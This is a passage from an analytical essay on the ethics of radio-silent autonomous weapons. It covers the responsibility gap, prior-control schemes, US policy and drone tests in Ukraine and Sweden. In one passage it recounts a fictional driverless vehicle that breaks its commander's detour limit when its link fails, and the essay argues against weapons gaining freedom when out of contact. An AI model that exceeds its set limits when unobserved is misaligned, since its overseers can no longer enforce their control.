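Other definitions are less demanding. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, agree that fear of an "accountability gap" was a chief motive for demanding meaningful human control. But their standard is that people make informed decisions about using a weapon, know enough to be sure the use is lawful, and are properly trained on a weapon that has been properly tested. They point out that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range already relies entirely on sensors and computers. A silent weapon could in principle meet their standard, which doesn't require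 a working link at the moment of the strike. Whether silence is compatible with meaningful human control therefore depends heavily on which definition is used.

### Whether every death needs someone to answer for it

Sparrow defends the first premise on grounds of respect and deterrence. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemy soldiers, we treat them "like vermin", and their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. Responsibility also matters for deterrence, because nobody can prosecute a war crime without identifying a culprit.

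Taken literally, though, the premise is too strong. Accidents happen in every war, and some are nobody's fault. Sparrow accepts this, and objects only to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. So the premise should say that armies must not use a weapon whose normal use produces deaths nobody can answer for. This version is easier to defend, but it makes a single crash in Zaporizhzhia weak evidence either way.

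Simpson and Müller think that even regular gaps in blame can be acceptable. They compare autonomous weapons to bridges. Public authorities decide how reliable a bridge must be, and engineers build it to that standard. If it then collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. Similarly, they argue, if the right standard allowed a weapon to attack one noncombatant for every 100 combatants, and everyone involved had done their job, nobody would be to blame for that one death. They allow this only if the weapon makes enemy civilians safer and is as safe as technology permits.

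An objector can reply that when a family asks why their son died, "he was the one in a hundred" is not a reason. But somebody set the standard, and that person can explain why it was not stricter. Simpson and Müller say that a drug company may be responsible for a rare side effect, and owe compensation, without being blameworthy for selling the drug. Their argument therefore weakens the first premise less than it seems to. It allows for deaths for which nobody deserves blame, but somebody still has to answer for the policy that led to them.

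### Control over a risk and control over a killing

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues against the claim that the commander lacks control. Under the paper's definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. In one example, which closely resembles a radio-silent weapon, a commander tells an autonomous weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and then has no communication with it. The weapon finds a target that it must strike immediately or not at all, and strikes it.

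The commander does not control whether the weapon strikes this particular target, because in a similar situation it might have struck something else, or nothing. But the strike can happen only if the weapon goes out, and the commander controls that. The commander therefore controls whether anyone faces the risk of this strike.

Three claims cannot all be true: the commander doesn't control A, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for A. Himmelreich rejects the third and holds the commander responsible for taking the risk instead. To show that this is enough, Himmelreich imagines a killer who exposes two victims to a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

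The killer wants someone to die, while a commander may sincerely hope that the weapon hits only soldiers. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and one ranger die. The leader has to answer for sending the rangers, even if it was a good decision and nobody should blame her for it.

Critics can reply that answering for a risk is different from answering for a killing, because the commander can explain why the patrol was worth the danger but not why the weapon selected this man. The same is true of artillery. If a shell hits a house by accident, the gunner can explain only why he fired, and most people accept that kind of answer. Sparrow accepts it too. He argues that if a weapon's autonomy amounts only to unpredictability, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the commander remains responsible. He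 finds a responsibility gap only for machines that act on something like their own reasons. A drone that matches camera images to pictures of propane tanks is far from doing that, so his 2007 argument probably doesn't apply to the weapons now flying over Ukraine.

Himmelreich's definition also has the odd result that the less a weapon discriminates, the more clearly its launcher controls whom it kills. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, on the zone chosen for the test near Bakhmut: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If Kokhanovskyy was right, whoever launched the drones controlled the death of every soldier there, since each would die if the launch went ahead and live if it did not. Critics can't want only this kind of control from a human; they also want someone to have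 judged whether each person was a proper target.

That makes the knowledge condition more important than Himmelreich allows. Himmelreich treats it briefly, arguing that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, and that armies will test weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. This is general knowledge about a type of weapon, whereas *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) considers what is known about a particular target. Devitt imagines a drone that normally identifies targets with its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communication, the camera alone may not provide enough justification for a strike, and the drone may have to withdraw.

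Devitt also notes that control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to arrive. An expert archer can wait for the wind to drop before shooting, but can do nothing about a gust while the arrow is in the air. If a child walks into a building after someone has launched a missile at it, people have traditionally regarded the death as terrible but not immoral, provided whoever launched it did their best with what they knew. A drone that searches for an hour before striking leaves much more time for a child to arrive.

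The launcher of a radio-silent weapon usually has enough control and knowledge to answer for the risk, but may not have enough to answer for the weapon's choice of a particular person. This gap is more likely when the search is longer and the area busier. The third premise is false if it means that nobody is answerable for anything, but it is often true of the decision about who dies.

### Sharing the blame

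Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, denies that a responsibility gap is possible. If the weapon is a genuine agent, it is responsible for what it does, and may also have rights that make it wrong to send it to war. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who designed, programmed and deployed it, according to what each knew or should have known and could have done differently. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, restates the argument and says that no AI program will ever be a genuine agent. Robillard also worries that talk of gaps gives designers and commanders an excuse.

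Sparrow's paper already answers this by arguing that some agents fall in between. Child soldiers make real decisions, so the adults who send them into battle don't fully control them, but the children are too young to be blamed for what they do. Simpson and Müller agree that such gaps in responsibility exist in civilian life. In 1993 two ten-year-olds murdered the toddler James Bulger, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, no one was fully responsible. But Simpson and Müller deny that child soldiers are a similar case. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, is responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it properly is negligence, and so is giving one to a machine that isn't. This seems right, and it removes most of the support that Sparrow's argument gets from the comparison with child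 soldiers.

A reader who commented on Robillard's 2017 post made a better objection. Even if someone is always responsible, it may be practically impossible to work out how much responsibility each person bears. Many people each contribute a little to what the weapon does, and no one can measure how much its learning weakened the connection between any of them and the death. Robillard replies in effect that people can still make such judgements, though they are difficult and imprecise, and points to liability for harmful medicines as a partial model.

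A simpler solution is to name one person in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high enough standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. That would ease Sparrow's worry about punishing officers unfairly, since the person held responsible would have volunteered. But a minister who signs for every drone may know nothing about the one that hit a bus, leaving a victim's family with someone to blame but no explanation.

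Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks all this is mostly unnecessary, because in almost every case some human is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for the consequences. This is the hardest of the replies to dispute, as long as someone can find out what the consequences were.

### What silence takes from the human

A human who supervises a weapon can stop it when it fails, answer for what it does, and make sure that a moral agent decides whether to kill. Radio silence affects each of these jobs differently.

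Radio silence weakens human control most by making failures harder to stop. Image recognition programs sometimes make mistakes that no person would, and researchers have tricked them into labelling a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle. A pilot watching a video feed would probably notice such a mistake. If the weapon is silent and cannot receive a recall order, the only protection after launch is any abort instructions that people loaded beforehand.

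The commander, the planners and the designers remain answerable for a strike made under radio silence, even though no operator approved it. But they can say less about it than an operator could, because they did not see the target when it was struck. An operator could say, "I looked, and I saw a fuel truck with nobody near it." A commander who launched a silent weapon can say only that there was good reason to expect a fuel truck with nobody near it. This may be an adequate answer if the truck was parked in a desert, but a poor one if it was in a town.

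The job of exercising moral agency is harder to assess. Critics think a decision to kill someone should come from a being that understands what it means to take a life. Somebody decides to launch a radio-silent weapon, but perhaps nobody decides that the particular person it kills should die. Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones because they fail to express respect for enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, calls this difference illusory. The reply is convincing for artillery, since a gunner who fires at map coordinates may have no idea who is there. It is less convincing for a rifle or a piloted drone, because whoever fires sees the target and can still decide not to shoot.

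What the weapon looks for also matters. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim". This understates their part, because on the investigators' account they also picked the gas station. But if the drone was aiming at propane tanks, neither a person nor a machine selected the three people who died. The complaint that nobody decided on a human being's death applies much more directly near Bakhmut, where software reportedly picked out the soldiers it killed.

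### Switching the link off and losing it

In Matthias's first Mars example, distance and a sandstorm took control away from the technician. Suppose instead that the weather is clear and the technician switches off the link to save the battery. The vehicle then falls into a hole that the technician would have seen through its camera in time. Almost everyone would say that someone was responsible.

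Himmelreich mentions tracing theories, which explain why. They hold that people can be responsible for something outside their control if it results from an earlier choice they did control. A driver who falls asleep can't steer, but could have stopped for the night. Similarly, an officer who keeps a working link switched off can't stop the weapon from hitting a bus, but could have kept the ability to do so.

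Choosing silence therefore weakens the objection as its proponents usually state it. The third premise is that nobody is answerable, but the officer who chose silence is. The choice also gives the victims a stronger grievance against the officer, who could have kept a human watching and decided not to. How much blame the officer deserves depends on the reasons. If transmitting would probably have got the crew killed, the officer may be in the position of the mountain rescue leader, who has to explain the decision but did nothing wrong. If silence was merely cheaper, the officer has a much worse explanation.

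But jamming does not always excuse the user. A commander who expects heavy jamming and sends a weapon that will keep attacking without its link has accepted nearly the same loss of control as one who chooses radio silence. The two cases differ most clearly when the jamming is unexpected, or when the weapon turns back after losing contact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes about drones in "dark mode" and "electronically jammed missions" as if they were the same.

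The person who decided that the drone would not transmit may not be the person who chose the target. Whoever decided to build or order the Molniya without an antenna probably was not planning to hit a particular gas station, and the crew that launched it had no radio to switch on. Himmelreich's argument applies only to commanders who have a real choice about deploying the weapon, and a junior crew with one type of drone and a direct order has less choice than a general. In such a case, part of the blame shifts from the crew to whoever supplied it with a drone that could not transmit. The crew is still responsible for any decision of its own to send such a drone to a place full of civilians.

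### When nobody can find out what the weapon saw

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when drones fly without any input from a pilot, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even after the strike. This problem is different from a lack of control, because a person may be fully responsible for a death without anyone being able to prove it.

Suppose an army sends a radio-silent drone to destroy a fuel truck, and it hits a bus. The recognition software may have mistaken the bus for the truck, in which case its designers may be responsible. The crew may have loaded the wrong target area. The drone may have aimed at the truck correctly but clipped a tree. Or the enemy may have moved the truck next to the bus a minute earlier. Images from the final seconds would rule out some of these explanations and might identify the cause. Without them, the designers and the crew can blame each other or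 bad luck.

An artillery shell sends back no video, but it avoids this problem because the gunner's coordinates record where the gunner meant it to land. A silent weapon that selects its own target does so after the last human instruction, so the mission file shows what it was supposed to look for but not what it found.

This weakens some of the philosophical replies more than others. Robillard wants investigators to examine everyone's contribution so that they can assign responsibility correctly and prevent the same harm from happening again, but they can't do that if they don't know what went wrong. Simpson and Müller need evidence from many strikes. They compare autonomous weapons to an anti-malarial drug that causes hallucinations in some patients. To judge whether the drug is acceptably safe, regulators have to count how many people took it and how many fell ill. An army that can't count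 the mistakes of its silent weapons can't tell whether they meet the standard that was supposed to make their failures blameless. The objection weakens Himmelreich's reply least, because an inquiry can judge from what the commander knew at launch whether the risk was reasonable.

Some evidence usually survives. Other people may have filmed the strike, and investigators can search the wreckage. But in Zaporizhzhia the wreckage left the drone's final aim uncertain, and an attacker who wanted to learn from the mistake would have needed the enemy to hand over the drone's computer.

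The missing evidence therefore strengthens the objection, but changes it from a claim that nobody is responsible for the death to a claim that nobody can discover who is responsible or whether they did wrong. If this happens routinely, it is a serious objection to the weapon, because the families Sparrow had in mind would still not learn why their relatives died. It supports requiring some other record or observer more directly than it supports a ban. The problem is the same whether the enemy jammed the link or the user switched it off, but a user who switched it off chose to do without the images, and it would be perverse to let that person cite their absence as a defence. Blaming the officer for everything the images might have explained would sometimes be unfair, for example if a programmer's error sent the drone into the bus, but the officer knew before launch that it might be impossible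 to find out the cause.

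## The reply that commanders can exercise control before launch

Even if nobody can fully answer for a silent weapon's selection of a particular person, somebody decided where to send it, what it should search for and when it should abort. Defenders of such weapons argue that armies have long controlled much of their firepower this way. A crew that lays an anti-tank mine or fires a long-range missile makes its decisions before the weapon detonates. Prior control means setting the targets, area, time and abort conditions before launch. Defenders hold that this is enough to keep a human responsible, as long as people do it carefully.

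### A thermostat set in the morning

Wood (2026) develops this argument in detail. Wood thinks that requiring humans to control every individual attack while it happens amounts to a disguised ban on autonomous weapons. The requirement would rule out the systems that protect ships and vehicles by shooting down incoming missiles. Few people object to these systems, although they often work without a human approving or overriding each shot. If humans control these systems, control can't require someone to watch every shot.

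Wood uses an office thermostat as an example of control without watching. Its owner sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it runs the heating and cooling by itself. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and could fall ill in a cold room. The owner has a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat can't detect such reasons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have argued that humans meaningfully control a machine only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons, and that autonomous weapons don't. Wood replies that by that standard, nobody controls a thermostat either.

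Wood then makes the thermostat smarter, since a device that just follows a number may seem too simple for the comparison. The new thermostat senses how warm its owner feels and learns from experience, and the owner can adjust it only early in the morning. On the day of the meeting, the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for the colleague. Wood concludes that the owner was in control all along but forgot about the colleague.

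The smarter thermostat is a good model of a silent weapon, because the weapon's settings can't be changed after launch. But the thermostat's owner knew about the meeting. If the colleague had dropped in unannounced at noon, the owner would have done nothing wrong, and the colleague would have been just as cold. The example therefore shows that people can control a machine they aren't watching, but not that settings chosen in the morning are good enough for a room anyone might enter.

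Wood replies that commanders can control an autonomous weapon by limiting what it can do before they launch it. Some limits come from the hardware, since a weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. The user then adds limits of time and place. Wood imagines a weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A responsible user would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night when farmers are at home. The user also decides what counts as a target, for example by requiring several sensors to agree, or by listing markings that rule an object out. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that humans have to be in only the policy loop.

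Suppose an officer wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and launches a weapon that can do it. Wood argues that the weapon attacks each vehicle there because the officer wanted it destroyed, even though the officer never saw it. If the weapon hits a bulldozer despite sensible precautions, the officer is like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. The soldier may have been wrong to throw it, but nobody would say that the grenade was out of human control.

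Wood excludes weapons that keep learning after launch, and says that none of this is an argument for using autonomous weapons. Wood also assumes that users are trying to obey the law, because rules make no difference to those who aren't. That is a fair assumption for a philosopher, but it means that people living near a gas station that someone has deliberately targeted can take little reassurance from the reply.

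### Extending the will and handing it over

Wood calls a machine "will-extending" when its users understand it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and use it to carry out their own decision. A "will-offloading" machine is one that people defer to, and the main example is software that recommends targets for a human to approve. The human gets involved only after the software has framed the decision, tends to trust the software, and may end up as one of the "meat-robots pressing buttons". An officer who plans carefully and launches a weapon that nobody can recall may therefore exercise more control than an analyst who approves every strike.

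This argument reverses the usual ranking, and it has some merit. But whether people hand over their will to a machine depends mostly on how they use it. An officer who loads the factory settings and takes the manufacturer's word that the drone can recognise a tank has deferred to a machine as much as the analyst has.

Wood is less convincing on unpredictability. To have control, a user must be able to reasonably foresee what the weapon will do. Wood concludes that people control even potentially unpredictable systems, just as soldiers control a bomb whose fragments scatter at random. Nobody can predict where one fragment will land, but armies know roughly how far fragments fly, so they can keep strikes a safe distance from a school. Image recognition software, however, may make mistakes that follow no known pattern. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describes software that reports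 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck, when the image shows cardboard cut-outs of wheels that the enemy put there to fool it. The figure measures how well the image fits the software's training, which can be quite different from the chance that a truck is there.

The comparison with fragments works if testers know how often a weapon makes mistakes and in what conditions. Otherwise, the user fails Wood's own condition for control. Wood would reply that the problem with using such a weapon is that it may break the rule that attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, not that the user lacks control. On this view, the user still counts as having control, but critics get most of what they want in practice, since nobody should launch the weapon on either view.

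### A map with an author and an expiry time

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, has proposed a way to record the control that commanders exercise before launch. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), the Lieber Institute article that sets out his scheme, describes requiring a human to approve every strike as "effectively dead". Approval depends on a working communications link, time to decide and an operator with enough attention, and the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Commanders are still responsible for how they fight, so Carey wants to tie that responsibility to decisions they can make at human speed.

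Before launch, commanders can choose a weapon's program, which sets the types of target it may attack, the rules it follows and how much it may do by itself. Commanders of Aegis warships already choose between such programs instead of approving every interception. But a ship moves slowly and mostly defends itself, whereas an attack drone may cross an inhabited village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy territory in a single flight. A program restrictive enough for the village would leave most of the drone's autonomy unused over the empty ground, and switching programs in flight would need a communications link.

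Carey therefore adds a map on which commanders divide the area of operations into cells and grade each cell by risk. Each type of weapon has a certified rating of how far its users can trust it with a given program. For each cell, commanders limit how much autonomy a weapon with a given rating may use and for how long. The weapon carries the map and changes its own program when it crosses a boundary. When the time limit expires, it switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation.

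None of this requires the weapon to transmit, but the weapon does have to know where it is, and navigation becomes less accurate without satellite signals. Carey would not certify a weapon to act autonomously in a cell if the weapon's likely position error is larger than the cell can tolerate. The rest of the scheme resembles how armies already mark zones where units may or may not fire.

Suppose a radio-silent drone takes off at 14:00. It is rated to attack armoured vehicles by itself, but only where there are no civilians or friendly troops.

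| Cell | What the commander has recorded | What the silent drone can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabited village | High risk: drones with this rating need direct human control | Fly across without striking |
| Friendly platoon | No strikes | Fly across without striking |
| Empty enemy ground | Low risk from 14:20 to 15:00: may attack armoured vehicles | Search and strike until 15:00, then stop |

A drone with a link could still attack a tank in the village if an operator took over. A silent drone can't hand control to anyone, so every cell that is too risky for its rating becomes a no-strike cell. That protects the villagers, but it also puts pressure on the commander to give the village a lower grade, since that is the easiest way to attack a tank parked there when a silent drone is the only weapon available. A commander who has to sign the grade will probably think harder before changing it.

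### What an investigator could find out

Suppose that at 14:50 the drone destroys a tractor on the supposedly empty ground and kills its driver. Under Carey's scheme every boundary has an author, a rating, a timestamp and an expiry, so an investigator has somewhere to start:

- *Did the commander classify the cell correctly?* Perhaps the commander relied on aerial photographs from 09:50, when the field was empty, and nobody looked again.
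- *Did the weapon earn its certificate honestly?* Perhaps the testers never showed its software a tractor.
- *Did the military need justify the designation?* Perhaps the enemy had no armour for miles around, and there was no good reason to open the cell at all.

Each answer identifies someone who made a real decision and had time to think. Holding that person responsible is better than blaming an operator who had a few seconds to approve a target a machine had picked.

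The investigator would also need to know whether the drone followed the map's rules. If its navigation had drifted, it may have been applying the rules for one cell while flying over another. The investigator can't learn that from the map, or what the drone took the tractor for, so part of the difficulty with unobserved strikes remains. Carey claims only that the scheme helps to close the accountability gap, which seems right, since it at least shows who accepted the risk.

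The tractor also shows why the age of the information matters. Suppose that farmers enter this cell at random times, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one has entered in the *t* hours since anyone last looked is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). This is about 10 per cent after one hour and about 39 per cent after the five hours between the photographs and the strike. A 40-minute window therefore does little to protect the farmer if the commander opens it based on five-hour-old photographs.

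Proponents can reply that people may move into the path of any weapon that takes time to arrive, and that commanders can check the area again just before launch, keep windows short and choose hours when few people are about. This reply is strong for farmland but weak for a busy street, where someone new walks past every minute. An accurate map of a town would probably have very few open cells. Carey accepts that "the real work" lies in grading the cells correctly and updating them as the fighting shifts.

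Carey also expects AI to become better than people at grading cells, and would welcome machine-drafted maps as long as humans make the final decisions. This risks bringing back a problem the scheme is supposed to solve. Carey complains that an operator who approves machine-picked targets in seconds is only putting a human signature on the machine's judgement, but an officer who quickly signs off 300 machine-drafted cells is doing much the same. Carey answers that an army can choose cells large enough for a human to review properly, though larger cells are also more likely to contain both a farmhouse and a trench.

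### The soldier with his hands up

Carey describes a low-risk cell as one without civilians or friendly forces, but such a cell could still contain an enemy soldier who is trying to surrender. The weapon could kill him even if the commander graded the cell correctly and the weapon worked exactly as its testers promised. Better intelligence before launch wouldn't help, because he may decide to surrender only when he sees the drone.

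The proponents' best answer is to let silent weapons attack only equipment. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) finds it easier to imagine showing that a weapon can accurately attack ships or aircraft than that it can accurately attack individual people, let alone judge whether they are combatants. According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross goes further and wants to ban autonomous weapons that target humans. If a drone looks only for tanks, a crew with enough warning can save itself by climbing out and running.

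This makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it, because a tank with a white flag on its turret still looks like a tank. Proponents can correctly add that an artillery shell can't accept a surrender either, and that nobody thinks this makes artillery unlawful. But a gunner usually doesn't have a weapon hovering above the target that could have waited. The longer a weapon searches, the more chances people have to surrender to it, and the odder it seems that no one is there to notice.

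### Signing for what nobody can foresee

Devitt proposes that commanders exercise prior control through an "advance control directive", which would cover periods when a machine is out of contact and humans can't intervene. The model is medicine's advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The control directive would describe the machine and the conditions it can cope with, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations that apply, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and how responsibility for the machine's behaviour is divided between the manufacturer and the commander. Before signing, the commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers and technical experts. They would slow the simulation down for weapons that act faster than people can think, and speed it up for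 those that spend weeks doing almost nothing.

The medical comparison helps with the worry that a commander might sign for something nobody could foresee. A patient's consent doesn't count for much if the doctors left out important facts. Devitt similarly holds that commanders can be responsible only if they were free to decide, well informed and capable of the job, and that nobody is morally responsible for what they could not have foreseen. So a signature can't make a commander responsible by itself, but it can show what the commander knew. If a drone fails in a way that nobody could have foreseen from its tests, the commander may not be to blame for the failure, but could still be at fault for sending a poorly understood weapon to a place with people in it.

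Devitt admits that advance care directives have often been disappointing. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but plenty of evidence shows that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Near the end of life a patient's condition changes quickly, and few planning conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. War should be even harder to plan for, because an enemy looks for situations that the planners missed. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind, and that its users can limit it to a few functions. This reply is reassuring for a torpedo sent to disable a ship, which Devitt lists among the less controversial uses, but much less so for a drone searching a town.

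Devitt also wants the machine to record what it does and pass the record to the commander when communication resumes. A reusable drone could do that after landing, but a silent weapon that explodes on its target never resumes communication.

Devitt calls this approach "meaningful human command". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a looser approach. They start from command by intent, which armies also call mission command, and treat the machine as a subordinate. Devitt expects orders for machines to spell out many more options than orders for people do. Hepworth and colleagues would instead have a commander state an intent and some limits, and rely on training and certification to make sure the machine interprets them properly.

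Hepworth and colleagues deny that the accountability gap is real, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to deployment. They would hold people accountable through the controls and norms of the whole military unit. For a silent weapon, Devitt's version is safer, because interpreting an intent leaves more to the machine and nobody can correct a misinterpretation during the flight. Spreading accountability across a unit also makes it easier for each member to blame someone else, which Carey's named authors are meant to prevent.

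### What American policy requires

The US Department of Defense has relied on a form of prior control since 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The directive, updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it, says the omission of "human in the loop" was deliberate. If American forces currently have a person make the final decision to engage, they are doing more than the directive requires.

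Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile used where communications don't work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds a target with image recognition software. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz thinks the two decisions before launch supply the human judgement, as they do for existing radar-guided missiles. Some kinds of autonomous weapon must also pass two extra reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding.

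The word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon require much more human oversight of an autonomous tank than of a missile fired at bombers. This is sensible by Horowitz's rule of thumb that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. But the same word would let officials approve very little prior control if they thought that was appropriate. Horowitz noted in May 2025 that the Trump administration might revise or replace the directive, though Hepworth and colleagues were still citing the 2023 version in 2026.

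Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, explains that under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits of time, area and other conditions should either end it or get further input from an operator before continuing. It isn't obvious what getting further input could mean for a weapon that is not allowed to transmit.

The weapon could break radio silence to request instructions. This might be worthwhile if the commander has decided in advance which questions justify the risk of transmitting, but a drone with no antenna can't do it. A drone could instead return to where it can communicate safely. The reconnaissance drone in Matthew Corbett's Modern War Institute essay does this when jamming cuts it off, and an armed drone could do the same. However, the target may have moved by the time the drone receives an answer, and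 an enemy could follow the drone back. If the weapon had a receive-only link, an operator could extend a time window or call off the strike in response to news from elsewhere, but wouldn't know if the weapon was in difficulty.

Planners might also load answers to likely questions before launch. These would be useful, but they are more detailed limits, and the duty to get further input applies once the weapon has reached its limits. A drone with no antenna and no way back can therefore comply only by ending the engagement. This rule is reasonable and a silent weapon can follow it, but how much it protects people depends on how tight the limits are. A drone allowed to search a whole district for three hours will rarely reach them.

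The directive, which Wood quotes, also calls for weapons that "provide transparent feedback on system status". A silent weapon can do this on the ground, but once it is in the air, its operators have to assume that nothing has changed.

### Losing permission and getting it back

Conditions often get worse without making a strike impossible. Smoke may hide the target for a while, or satellite navigation may become unreliable. Most people would agree that a weapon should then be able to do less without a human. Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute is about what should happen when conditions improve.

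If a weapon regains its full permission to strike as soon as one reading looks good, an enemy could make it flip between striking and not striking by switching interference on and off. Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Permission to strike should return only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, a separate source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh approval. A home thermostat uses a similar principle, which engineers call hysteresis. It leaves a gap between the temperatures at which it turns the heating on and off, so that the boiler doesn't start and stop all day.

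Suppose a drone is following a tank, loses sight of it in smoke for half a minute, and then gets one clear image of something that looks like a tank. Oktenli's rule would make the drone keep looking when it might otherwise strike at once, and the next few images may show a combine harvester. Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence it was based on, so the drone couldn't use its permission to attack the first vehicle to justify attacking another.

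One objection is that the enemy will jam everything constantly to create a safe area for itself. Oktenli replies that letting a weapon keep its full powers when it can't see properly doesn't defeat jamming, and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". A weapon that has lost permission to strike can still navigate, watch or return. Withdrawing permission will sometimes let a real tank escape, which an army that is losing a war may find hard to accept. But a commander who wants a weapon to strike on poor evidence can at least say so beforehand and take responsibility for it.

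The rule needs some adjustment for silent weapons. A missing radio link can't count as a fault, or the drone would never have permission to strike. An operator can't give fresh approval unless the drone can receive signals. The remaining checks are whether a detection persists and whether other onboard sensors confirm it. Both help against smoke and brief interference, but a program that consistently mistakes harvesters for tanks will make the same mistake in every frame. Only testing before launch or a different kind of sensor is likely to catch that error.

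Hepworth and colleagues describe a machine that does the opposite in a fictional story. A driverless vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital, with orders to consult the commander before any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's request for permission fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when contact returns. The vehicle therefore had more freedom without the link, because it put the commander's overall purpose ahead of the 5 per cent limit.

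For an ambulance this seems right, since the soldier might die while it waited for an answer. With a weapon, waiting usually does less harm, because a tank that gets away may be attacked later, while a mistaken attack kills people who should not have died. There are exceptions, such as a missile defence system that has seconds to save a ship. But a weapon that gives itself more freedom when out of contact makes prior control nearly worthless, because the limits stop applying when nobody can enforce them.

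### Near Bakhmut and on a Swedish test range

In the 2024 test near Bakhmut, the users reportedly chose a zone and wanted everything in it destroyed. If the drones were good at that, they extended their users' will, and by Wood's standard this could well count as human control. But such control guarantees little, because users can have it and still want the wrong thing. Destroying everything in that zone would have included attacking any wounded soldier or medic there.

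Wood could answer that other rules of war deal with this, and that control was only ever a minimum. That is a fair defence, but it means that proving a silent weapon was under human control establishes rather little. Carey's scheme is more demanding, because it lets a weapon act autonomously in a low-risk cell only against a defined class of targets, and "everything" hardly meets that condition. The people who planned the test may have had good evidence that there were no civilians in the area, in which case the geographic limits were the stronger part of their prior control. They seem to have put almost no limits on what the drones could attack once there.

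A Swedish test in January 2026 had more of the elements that proponents ask for. A small drone made by BAE Systems, running software from the company Scaleout, flew over a test range and found several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), people had defined the mission and its parameters, and someone pressed a button to start it. The drone also relied on a map drawn by humans, according to the headline of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). The drone therefore chose its target from the objects it found, within an area and by criteria that people had set.

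That is close to Wood's officer with the grid square, and it shows that the technical half of prior control can work. But the test wasn't radio-silent. InternetUA reports that the drone stayed connected throughout, with a pilot on standby who wasn't needed. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises the demonstration as autonomy that does not depend on continuous radio links. Both can be true, since a drone can have a link without using it. The link still matters for safety, because the pilot could presumably have stopped the drone if it had started towards the wrong vehicle.

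A single successful run is also very little evidence of how often the software would choose wrongly. A test range is about the easiest place to map. The organisers presumably knew what every object on it was, because they had put it there, and no civilian vehicle, such as a farmer's tractor, would cross it after they had finished the map.

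## Whether a weapon must cut its link to survive

Human control has to come entirely from planning before launch only if nobody can watch the strike. Many advocates of autonomy expect that to be the normal case. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, warns that the United States will keep fielding systems that "collapse the moment the battlefield cuts the cord". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the link to an operator as the critical weakness of today's drones, because electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can sever it. By contrast, Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, defends keeping a human on the loop.

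Every item on the CSIS list is a way a radio link can fail. In Ukraine, both armies now use a link that radio receivers can hardly detect, so these failures don't mean a weapon must operate without any link.

### A cable in place of a radio

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable from a spool as it flies. Braszko (2025), in *Fiber Optic Drones*, a guide from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, explains that video and commands both travel along the cable, so the pilot can watch the target in real time and steer until the drone hits it. The drone sends no radio signal, but it has a human in the loop throughout.

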